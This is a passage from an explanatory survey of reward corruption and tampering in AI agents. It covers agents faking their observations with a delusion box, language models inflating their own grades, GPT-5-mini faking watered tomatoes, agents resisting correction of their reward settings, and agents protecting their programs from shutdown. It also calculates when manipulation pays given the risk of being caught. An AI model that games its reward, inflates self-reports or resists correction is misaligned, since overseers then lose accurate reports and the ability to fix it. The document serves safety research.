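The result is a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, in which $C_s$ maps the true reward in state $s$ to the reward the agent observes. Where $C_s$ leaves its input unchanged, the observed reward is correct. In the example of a shower that damages a robot's sensor, $C_s$ maps every true reward to 1, the maximum. The agent knows which true reward functions $R^*$ and corruption functions $C$ are possible, but not which ones are actual. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy chosen with knowledge of both from the start.

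If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, no agent can do well. To see why, take any combination of the two and build its mirror image:

$$R^*_{-}(s) = 1 - R^*(s) \qquad\qquad C^{-}_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$$

An agent can't tell from its observed rewards alone whether the signal is accurate or whether the true rewards and the signal are both reversed, because the two reversals cancel. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 when it showers and 0 when it bakes cakes. Either these observations are right, or baking is worth 1, showering is worth 0 and the signal reverses them. Over ten steps, a robot that always showers earns a true reward of 10 in the first world and 0 in the second, while one that always bakes earns 0 and 10. Whatever the robot does, its totals in the two worlds add up to 10, so in one of them it earns 5 or less. Its regret there, the shortfall from the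 best possible total, is at least 5. Tossing a coin at each step gives an expected regret of exactly 5 in both worlds. In general, Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

They say this isn't surprising, because when any corruption is possible the observed reward has no connection with the true one. A second theorem is more discouraging. It assumes that only a limited number of states, two or more, can be corrupt, and that the environment is easy, with plenty of high rewards and no traps. Everitt and colleagues constructed a family of such environments and compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that uses observed reward as evidence about true reward. In the worst case, both lose almost all the reward they could have earned. With ten states that might be corrupt, each loses 0.9 of a possible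 reward of 1 per step, for as long as it runs.

The agent that treats reward as evidence fails because it can't tell where the evidence is bad. It explores, then settles in the state it thinks is probably best. But the family includes another environment that would have produced the same observations, where that state has the lowest true reward. De Font-Reaulx's agent could ignore the signal from a button because it knew that the button produced the signal regardless, but treating reward as evidence doesn't protect an agent that lacks such knowledge.

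### Reports from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so if the reward reported there is too high, the agent has no other report to check it against. Everitt and colleagues instead give the agent "decoupled feedback", which lets it learn about one state's reward while in another. At each step, the agent receives the name of a randomly chosen state and a report of that state's reward, which may be blank.

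The table covers three states of the apricot room. In the first, the robot has put an apricot on the plate. In the second, it is leaning on the reward button while the plate is empty. In the third, it is idle in the kitchen. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and leaning on the button corrupts any information the robot receives about the button. Each row shows the information the robot receives while it is in one of the states.

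| Where the robot is | Report on the apricot | Report on the button | Report on the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the apricot | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At the button | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A robot without decoupled feedback sees only the diagonal from top left to bottom right: 1 for the apricot, 1 for the button and 0 for the kitchen. Suppose it knows that at most one state gives false reports. Then either all three observations are right or exactly one is wrong. The robot can't tell which of these four possibilities is true, so it doesn't know whether the button is worth anything.

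With decoupled feedback, the robot is told in two other places that the button is worth 0. If the button were worth 1, both places would have to be corrupt, but the robot knows that at most one is. It can therefore conclude that the button is worth 0 and that the place where it was told otherwise is the corrupt one.

If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can find the true reward of a state by majority vote once it has reports about that state from more than $2q$ states. A single report is enough if it comes from a state that the designers have made safe, such as the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent whose reports meet one of these conditions for every state learns the true reward function in a finite expected time, and that its average regret then falls to zero. An ordinary agent receives reports about each state from only one state, so it meets the majority-vote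 condition only when $q$ is 0.

Everitt and colleagues judge other ways of teaching an agent by the same standard. Careful human evaluations of situations the agent isn't currently in can meet it. Stories can too, because they can describe almost any situation and the agent can receive them almost anywhere. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the goal by watching a person act, is a borderline case because the agent can learn only about states that are easy to reach. Cohen sees the same ambiguity in this method as in the magic box. An agent that watches recordings of human actions might conclude that the actions were meant to do some good, or that they were meant to get human-like actions recorded on the machine.

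The guarantee for decoupled feedback holds only if corruption depends on where the agent is and not on what the report is about. The button meets this condition. The wax apricot doesn't, because a person who mistakes wax for fruit will praise it wherever the agent is, and most of the reports will be wrong. Decoupled feedback helps in that case only if some reports come from people who check differently, for instance by biting the apricot.

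The theorem also does not remove Cohen's ambiguity, because it concerns an agent that already takes its reports to be about apricots, buttons and kitchens. Another agent with the same reports might take its goal to be receiving reports of 1, and no number of extra reports would refute that.

### Choosing at random among good options

When an agent can't cross-check its rewards, randomness can limit the damage from corrupt rewards. A quantilising agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, rather than going to the state with the highest observed reward. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one.

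Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. The goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, a standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.009, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilising agents observed about the same reward, but their true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. Their true reward varied widely between runs, since an agent that happened to pick the corrupt tile stayed there.

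Cohen considers another version that imitates a person but chooses only from the best small fraction of what that person might do. He worries that an imitator is never quite sure what a person would do, so it might give a one-in-a-million chance to some disastrous action merely because it can't rule it out. If it then chooses from the best trillionth of the possibilities, it can choose that action and has become an ordinary maximiser.

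### One verified record

Extra information protects an agent only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests this on language models with a game that has the same structure as the mirror-image proof. One of two buttons earns a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds the reports may reverse, either because the buttons have swapped or because the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of the truth. The reports are identical in both cases.

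Nik Khah then added one verified record, which showed the real result of a later round next to the result the scorekeeper had reported. Under the rules of the game, a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round, so the scorekeeper is honest if the two numbers match and lying if they differ.

The two largest models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, correctly identified a lying scorekeeper at least 99.6% of the time but were much worse at identifying an honest one. Even when nothing in the game had changed and the record confirmed the honest scorekeeper's report, Qwen labelled the scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time and Llama 26%. When the buttons really had swapped, Qwen made this mistake 58% of the time and Llama 48%. Qwen also did much worse when the record was for round 6 than when it was for round 5, although the correct answer was the same in both cases.

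The 38% is the most reliable of these results. Qwen answered perfectly in the same situation when the prompt stated what had happened, so it could read the question. The other three figures are doubtful under rules that Nik Khah set in advance. Both models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, without any written reasoning, so current models that reason first may do far better. An agent that made this mistake about its own rewards would not be misled by a broken signal, but it would be hard to correct because it would often dismiss accurate feedback when its designers changed the goal.

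## Agents that control the evidence of their own success

Decoupled reports and verified records help an agent only if the agent can't decide what they contain. Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a thought experiment without that safeguard. A device called the delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and lets the agent replace its observations with ones it chooses.

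With the box in place, every action has two parts. One is an ordinary action in the world, and the other is a program $d_t$ that the box runs on whatever the world sends back:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is what the agent would have observed without the program, and $o_t$ is what it actually observes. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. In the apricot room, the agent could write a program that turns a picture of an empty plate into a picture of a plate with an apricot. This input tampering faces no obstacles, since the agent gives up nothing to do it and the rest of the world has no access to the program.

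### Which agents would use the box

Ring and Orseau compared four ideal planners modelled on AIXI. All four have unlimited computing power, and they differ mainly in what they value.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward number among its observations | Yes, to receive a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that pass a test for the goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce observations that pass |
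| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Not consistently |

Let $P$ be the probability that the reinforcement learning agent gives to having a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes a full reward in every world that has no box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

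$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If fetching apricots earns 0.8 on average, $P$ must exceed about 0.83. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be that confident. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) used a narrower version of the box that alters only the reward, for example when an agent sets its reward sensor to always report 1.

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward. It applies a test to its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of passing. Suppose that fetching an apricot takes five steps and a single faked picture would pass the test. Fetching it is then worth at most 1/32 and using the box is worth at least $P/2$, so the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds 1/16. Removing the reward channel would not have protected the designer. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, regards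 the box as the natural extension of wireheading to agents that have no reward signal.

The prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes until it has learned what kind of world it is in, and it makes more of them in complicated worlds. It needs fewer mistakes to learn that it has a box than to learn everything about the world behind the box. Once it is confident about the box, it can use it to feed itself a constant stream of observations and never make a wrong prediction again.

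The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from the box, because it wrote the program that produces the observations. Using the box also blocks observations it could use to learn about the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau concluded that this agent might be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence.

That recommendation has two weaknesses. An agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason to put an apricot on a plate, so it avoids the box but doesn't do the designer's task. It can also get stuck on noise. Ring and Orseau's agent seeks observations it considers improbable. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, placed a tile that emits random observations next to the starting position. The agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly. A later design, which values information about which environment it is in, explored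 normally. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the same weakness in any environment with randomness.

### Valuing a model of the world

The three agents that use the box judge their success by what they observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that an agent instead judge its success by what it believes about the world. He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is satisfied that they are reasonably happy. A film fills his senses with false information, but he knows it is a film and doesn't revise his beliefs about the dogs.

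An agent of this kind works in two steps. It first finds the model $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then considers every sequence $z$ of hidden states that the world might have gone through, and weights the utility of each by its probability:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

In the apricot room, the hidden states include whether there is an apricot on the plate. If the agent programs the box to show a picture of an apricot, the agent's history includes that program. Under the model, the program explains the picture, so the probability of a real apricot doesn't change. De Font-Reaulx's agent discounts a pleasant signal from a button for the same reason.

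Hibbard worked through two small examples. In one, the agent can observe a variable that is true or false, keeps its value for four steps, and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. Using the box to hide the variable would lower its average to 0.5, so it doesn't use it. In the other example, the agent has to match a variable that it can only infer from two others. It also avoids the box, because using it would make its guesses worse.

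In both examples, the agent scores lower if it deceives itself, because its score depends on up-to-date information. Hibbard notes that an agent would not need new information if the world were deterministic and the agent had already learned it perfectly. Such an agent would still gain nothing from a fake apricot, but it would also have no reason to keep its view clear.

A harder problem is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes supplying descriptions, images or other specifications, which a program later matches to something in the model. A specification might match nothing, or it might match the wrong thing, as a photograph of an apricot would if the model had a single category for everything that looks like one. Hibbard leaves the matching method to other research and expects designers to know enough about the physical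 world to write specifications that work. The model must also be accurate, although he points out that a bad model causes simpler disasters, such as a person shooting themselves because they mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

### What a reward based on belief requires

Hibbard argued from examples, but in 2021 Everitt and colleagues set out the assumptions under which a similar design would remove an agent's motive to tamper with its inputs. Their test case is a grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around. It earns 1 for every diamond it sees in a goal area and loses 1 for every rock, but it can see only four squares at a time. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to one of those squares, like a small picture taped to part of a camera lens. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, but adding a fifth removes them all. The agent earns the most by collecting four fakes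 and then looking at the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. In their diagrams of cause and effect, an agent can have such a goal only if a chain leads from its actions through the event to its reward. For a standard reinforcement learning agent, a chain runs through the faked observations, so the agent may have an instrumental goal to fake them.

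An agent that shares a camera with the reward function has a reason not to fake what the camera shows, because every fake picture also hides something the agent may need to see. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes that reason and so makes tampering more attractive. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent can likewise fake its reward and still see the world, whereas their goal-seeking agent has to blind itself.

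One theoretical solution is a reward function that takes every action and observation as input and rewards the agent for following one exact sequence of moves. In the diamond grid, that sequence is one step up, one step right, and then stopping. Such a function exists whenever some fixed way of acting does the task reliably, but it is not useful in practice because a designer who knew the moves could program them directly.

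The more useful solution follows Hibbard and applies the reward function to the agent's belief state $B_t$, its internal summary of what it thinks is going on:

$$R_t = R(B_t; \Theta^R)$$

Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its own predictive model if the reward function is fixed, the predictive model is private (it affects the world only through the agent's actions), and the agent plans as though it will keep using its present model. An agent that takes future changes to its model into account may instead have an instrumental goal to prevent them, which could mean resisting further training. The proof does not address whether an agent that meets the three conditions would learn well.

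That last danger comes from how models encode beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence that the plate is full as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old encoding would then reward an empty plate.

Even an agent with no wish to corrupt its model can defeat the design by seeking out belief states that the reward function wrongly scores as success. The agent's beliefs also have to include the relevant fact. Training a model to predict camera images encourages it to distinguish real apricots from wax ones only if some future image would differ, for example because somebody takes a bite. Everitt and colleagues think a reward function could encourage the agent to make such checks by giving reward only when success is clear.

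### A reward with a ceiling

Another way to weaken the motive for tampering is to limit how much reward it can bring. Drive-reduction rewards do this by giving an agent internal needs, similar to hunger, and rewarding it for relieving them. The agent can't be rewarded for relieving more need than it started with. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether that limit keeps the agent working on its task when it can also relieve its needs by pressing a button.

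Metoyer's agents had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. A new view reduces the first need by 0.1, and picking something up or opening a door reduces the corresponding need by 1, though never below 0. The total drive $D$ is the sum of the squares of the needs, and the reward for each step is the fall in the drive:

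$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Over an episode of $T$ steps, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel:

$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\cdots+(D_{T-1}-D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

Metoyer shows that the discounted total can't exceed 0.75 either. Each intermediate drive is subtracted at one step and added back at the next, when the discount makes it count slightly less. Because the drive is never negative, this lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. The limit applies to every policy, including one that uses the button, because the button only sets the drive to 0.

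Pressing repeatedly adds little reward. The first press, at the start of an episode, gives a reward of 0.75. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step for seven steps and nothing relieves them, the drive rises to 3 × (7/160)², or about 0.0057. Another press gives a reward of 0.0057, but the agent lost the same amount while the needs were growing.

This reward is close to potential-based shaping, with the negative of the drive as the potential. Potential-based shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so this reward should leave it almost unchanged, and it did. But the proof does not cover whether a learner will find that policy.

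### Satisfied agents that didn't solve the task

Metoyer used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In KeyCorridor, it uses a key to reach a ball behind a locked door. The agent earned a reward of up to 1 for success, with slightly less for slower solutions. For the reset button, Metoyer used an action that normally does nothing. Agents trained for two million steps per run with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm. A run counted as solved if the agent's average success rate over the last tenth of training was at least 90%.

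The DoorKey runs covered two rates of growth, with and without normalisation. With normalisation, the algorithm rescales its estimates within each batch of how good each action was.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with the button | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
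| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Agents with the button solved the task in 2 of 80 DoorKey runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. Metoyer had expected 6 of the 20 KeyCorridor runs with the button to succeed.

These agents had no incentive to give up on the task. An episode that doesn't solve it earns at most 0.75. Metoyer found the shortest solution for each of 200 random layouts of each task and calculated what it would earn with one or two button presses added. The lowest result was 1.462 after discounting. In a smaller, simplified grid where Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly, the button improved that policy by only 0.012 at the slower rate of growth and 0.048 at the faster one. Metoyer checked the 200 layouts after the experiments and assumed that the agent can see the whole grid, whereas the trained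 agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch. That difference is unlikely to explain the result, since the agents without the button usually solved the tasks with the same limited view.

The agents' behaviour remained close to random, although calling it wireheading suggests that they pressed the button obsessively. An agent choosing among the seven actions at random would press the button on 14% of steps. These agents pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps at the slower rate of growth and 19% to 27% at the faster rate. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents, they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum relief but less than half of the total reward that solving the task would have brought.

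Of these 80 DoorKey agents, 79 reached the goal at least once, and half had reached it by about step 27,000. Of the 77 that reached the goal but ended up failing, only 7 had partly learned the task before they declined. The other 70 reached the goal by chance and never learned to return to it.

Metoyer's explanation is that an agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full 640-step episode, which is enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the available relief. To get more relief, it mainly has to learn when to press. Every press gives an immediate signal, while the goal gives a rare one, and normalising the two together may drown out the rare one. Metoyer hasn't tested this. The agents also failed without normalisation, but so did agents that had only the task reward, so those runs don't show whether normalisation caused the failure.

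With normalisation on, agents given only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the relief reward raised that to 20, but adding the button as well lowered it to 1, fewer than with the task reward alone.

### A price on the button

Metoyer then charged the agents for each press, using DoorKey with the slower growth and normalisation.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
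|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In the simplified grid, the best policy stops using the button when the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114, which lies between the penalty that failed (0.01) and the one that worked (0.1). The way an untrained agent behaves may matter as much. An agent acting at random presses the button 91 times per episode. At a penalty of 0.1, those presses subtract about 9 from its reward, far more than the 0.75 that relief can add. At 0.01 they subtract 0.91, about the same as the relief. A penalty of 0.1 fully restored performance on the task by the end of training, but the agents learned more slowly than those without a button, and 7 of the 20 still pressed it at least once per episode.

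Some agents without the button gamed the relief reward by dropping the key and picking it up again. In DoorKey with normalisation, none of 20 agents did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 did at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. It was a bad strategy because the other two needs stayed near their maximum and the total relief was negative. It never happened in DoorKey without normalisation, and in KeyCorridor the agents stopped doing it as they learned the task.

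Metoyer wrote down 23 hypotheses before training, and the evidence did not support 9 of them. One was a formula for how tempting the key trick should be. Another was that agents adopt the trick because they haven't yet found the goal, but when they started in the room with the goal, 10 of 20 still used it, compared with 9 before. Metoyer also predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would leave most agents pressing the button and only 3 of 20 solving the task. Metoyer correctly predicted the main result, that the button displaces the task, in both environments.

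The experiments used two easy tasks and one learning algorithm, PPO, with almost the same settings throughout. They didn't test changes to PPO's bonus for varied behaviour, which could well matter when the failure is that agents keep acting almost randomly. A programming flaw also made each training environment miss door openings during its first episode. Metoyer can't say how much this affected learning, but it doesn't affect the ceiling.

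### A model that grades its own work

Metoyer's reset yields almost nothing after the first press. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting studied a manipulation that pays the maximum every time. They begin with a lemma about rewards between 0 and 1, which needs three conditions:

- Manipulating the measurement earns a reward of 1 in every state.
- Honest actions earn at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1.
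- The agent can manipulate the measurement in every state.

An agent that always manipulates earns $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest return possible. If it takes one honest action and then does as well as it can, it earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later. The advantage of manipulating is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}}$$

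If honest work earns 0.8, manipulating is better by at least 0.2, whatever the discount factor.

To test this, Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They compared three training setups. In "Control", the reward was an external score. In "Honest", the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score. In "Selfgrade", the model's grade was the reward. "Honest" and "Selfgrade" used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from using the model's grade as the reward.

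The self-graded Llama model soon earned about 0.95 per summary, while the external score of its summaries was about 0.05. With the external reward, that score was about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the reward did not depend on the grade, so the model was overconfident even when higher grades earned it nothing. The difference between the two figures probably reflects worse summaries as well as higher grades.

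The 0.55 figure may exaggerate the model's overconfidence because the external score, ROUGE, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and a good summary can score well below 1. The comparison between the two arrangements doesn't have this problem because both used the same scale. Inflation was much smaller on tasks with a clear right answer. For film reviews it was about 0.20 with self-grading, and for both reviews and arithmetic it was near zero or negative when the reward ignored the grade.

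Self-grading didn't always destroy accuracy. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up. But correct answers earned no reward here. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do the arithmetic, and a reward that didn't depend on its answers gave it little reason to change them. The lemma is compatible with this, since it predicts that the model will give itself full marks but not what answer it will produce.

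### If the agent might lose access

The experiment is designed to meet the lemma's third condition, because the model fills in a grade every round and nobody objects if the grade is absurd. The condition might not hold outside an experiment, where somebody could notice an absurd grade.

Suppose that each manipulation carries a probability $p$ that people switch the agent off for good, after which it earns nothing. Always manipulating is then worth $1/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, compared with $r_{\text{task}}/(1-\gamma)$ for always working honestly. Manipulation is better only if

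$$p < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{1-r_{\text{task}}}{r_{\text{task}}}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and honest work worth 0.8, honest work is the better choice once the chance of getting caught at each step exceeds about 0.0025, or 1 in 400. If honest work earns only 0.2, as the summaries did, this limit rises to about 0.04. The threat of getting caught therefore works best on agents that are good at the task and give distant rewards a lot of weight.

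Those agents also have the most to gain from preventing discovery. Ring and Orseau consider this in the second half of their paper, where the environment can read and rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives no reward. As long as the reinforcement learning agent keeps its own program, it can use the delusion box to receive a reward of 1 at every step. It therefore gets the most reward by keeping its program intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. Cohen's agent, which defends the paper in front of its camera, is in the same situation.

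An agent that has to blind itself to use the box faces a harder choice, because it can't watch for danger while it is deluded. Ring and Orseau think a goal-seeking agent might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating before it uses the box. It might instead leave the box alone and pursue the real goal, but it might still choose the box if pursuing the goal looked dangerous. So when an agent is unsure whether it can manipulate its evidence, what it does depends on whether it can reduce that uncertainty itself. A system that can influence its supervisors perhaps could, unlike a language model that only fills in a grade.

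### Bad incentives and bad learning

Metoyer's agents could press the button at every step, so the lemma's third condition held for them too. The first condition failed because the button couldn't give the maximum reward more than once. An incentive analysis like Everitt and colleagues' would have revealed a problem with the self-graded reward but little wrong with the capped one, even though the capped reward displaced the task.

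These two kinds of failure had different remedies. Africa and Ting took the grade out of the reward, which removed the motive to inflate it. They warn that a model aware of its situation might still inflate its grades to influence whether its developers deploy it. Metoyer left the button in place but penalized pressing it, which stopped it from interfering with learning. The language models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and trained for 500 rounds on 100 examples per task, and Metoyer's networks were tiny. Because both studies are small, they are better evidence that these failures exist than of how often either would occur in a large system.

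There is some sign that larger language models tamper with their inputs without being trained to. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the AI safety gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. In one of them, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket to make them all look watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini received an observed reward of 13.26 but got 3.41 on a hidden score based on the tomatoes that were actually watered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 5.01 on both.

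The prompts showed the models the grid and the available moves but never stated the task, so a model could have used the bucket without meaning to fake anything. In a different gridworld, a model's apparently good behavior was accidental. It seemed willing to let itself be switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao left the tomatoes out of their training experiments, but they trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on a boat race that rewards crossing arrows in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 this way, with a hidden score near 0. A much larger model that completed laps without any training earned an observed reward of 24, so the smaller models had little to gain from switching to laps. Unlike Metoyer's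 agents, which never settled on a strategy, they settled on this one without ever trying a lap. Encouraging more random behaviour had no effect at a low setting and produced gibberish at a setting ten times higher.

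## Agents that rewrite or protect their own reward function

A delusion box changes the reward function's input but not the function itself. The function is usually a program on a nearby computer, and an agent that can access that computer may be able to edit the program. Users also edit it when they notice that it rewards the wrong thing. So an agent can do harm by changing the reward function against its designers' wishes or by preventing them from changing it.

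### Rocks and diamonds

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues put both dangers into another version of their grid, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designer again wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but here two settings, each +1 or −1, determine the reward at every step:

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t D_t + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t K_t$$

Here $D_t$ and $K_t$ are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area. The intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but by mistake the agent starts with them reversed. A user stands on the direct route from the agent's starting square to the objects, and stepping on the user's tile corrects the settings. Each setting also has its own tile, which flips the setting's sign when the agent steps on it. The user expects the agent not to step on those tiles or walk around the user, so doing either is tampering.

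Suppose there is one rock and one diamond. The agent's best plan is to bring only the rock to the goal area under its initial settings, or only the diamond under the corrected ones, for a reward of 1 per step in either case. But if both settings are +1, it can bring both objects and receive 2. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so it does this, for example by keeping away from the user, stepping on the diamond tile and pushing everything into the goal area. The intended reward for that result is 1 − 1 = 0.

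A designer can't penalize an agent for replacing its reward function by writing the penalty into the original function, because that function no longer applies after the replacement.

### Paths from action to reward

To find incentives like this one, Everitt and colleagues use their diagrams of cause and effect, called causal influence diagrams, which have an arrow wherever one thing can affect another. For the standard agent, two paths lead from an action to the next reward:

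$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The designer wants the agent to earn its reward by the path on the left, through the state of the world (here, the positions of the objects). The path on the right goes through the settings, so the agent may have an incentive to change them. But it may have none, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it. We can therefore use a diagram to rule out an incentive, if it has no such path, but not to prove that one exists.

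### Judging the future by the present reward function

One remedy comes from *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003; later version 2007), which describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the utility function that assigns a value to possible futures. The program makes a change only after proving that it will bring more utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search for something better. The proof uses the program's current utility function, so the program can adopt a new one only if it is provably better by the current one's standards.

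Everitt and colleagues apply the same principle to reward. An agent choosing at time $k$ stops adding up the rewards it will receive and adds up the rewards that its present function would give:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent can't affect $\Theta_k$, which was already in force when it made its choice. Flipping the diamond setting no longer gives diamonds any value in its plans, so it has no reason to flip the setting to get a higher reward.

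How much protection this gives depends on what the utility function measures. The typical utility function in Schmidhuber's paper is the expected total of the rewards the machine receives as inputs. A machine could keep that function intact and still feed itself reward inputs. Schmidhuber mentions "uninteresting" environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action that stimulates its pleasure centre. It might then delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, to repeat the action faster.

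### A reason to resist correction

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps pursuing it. Omohundro's example in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a chess robot that would resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

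The rocks-and-diamonds world shows how an agent can preserve a mistaken goal. Suppose an agent judges the future by its present settings and foresees how a change in them would affect its behaviour. For simplicity, suppose also that it can have an object in the goal area for 100 steps. If it avoids the user, it brings the rock and scores 100. If it visits the user, its settings will change to favour diamonds and it will bring the diamond instead, which scores −100 by its present settings. Visiting the user would therefore lower its score by 200, and it keeps away from both the user and the settings tiles. By the designer's standards, the visit would have raised the score by 200.

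The corresponding path in the diagram is longer than the standard agent's:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R(S_3;\Theta_1)$$

The agent judges the objects by its current reward settings. Changing those settings would change its later actions, and therefore the objects, so it now has a reason to protect its reward function rather than rewrite it. Convincing the agent that its settings are a mistake wouldn't help, because nothing in its calculation represents what the designer intended.

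But Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to every agent. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine a capable agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent types the command depends on how it calculates the value of making that change.

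To illustrate the difference, suppose the agent earns an average of 0.5 per step from chess, but would earn only 0.1 from it once its utility no longer depended on winning. With a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 1 per step forever is worth 10.

| Type of agent | How it values the future | Keeping its utility function | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
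| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that its behaviour won't change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for changes in its behaviour | 5 | 1 |

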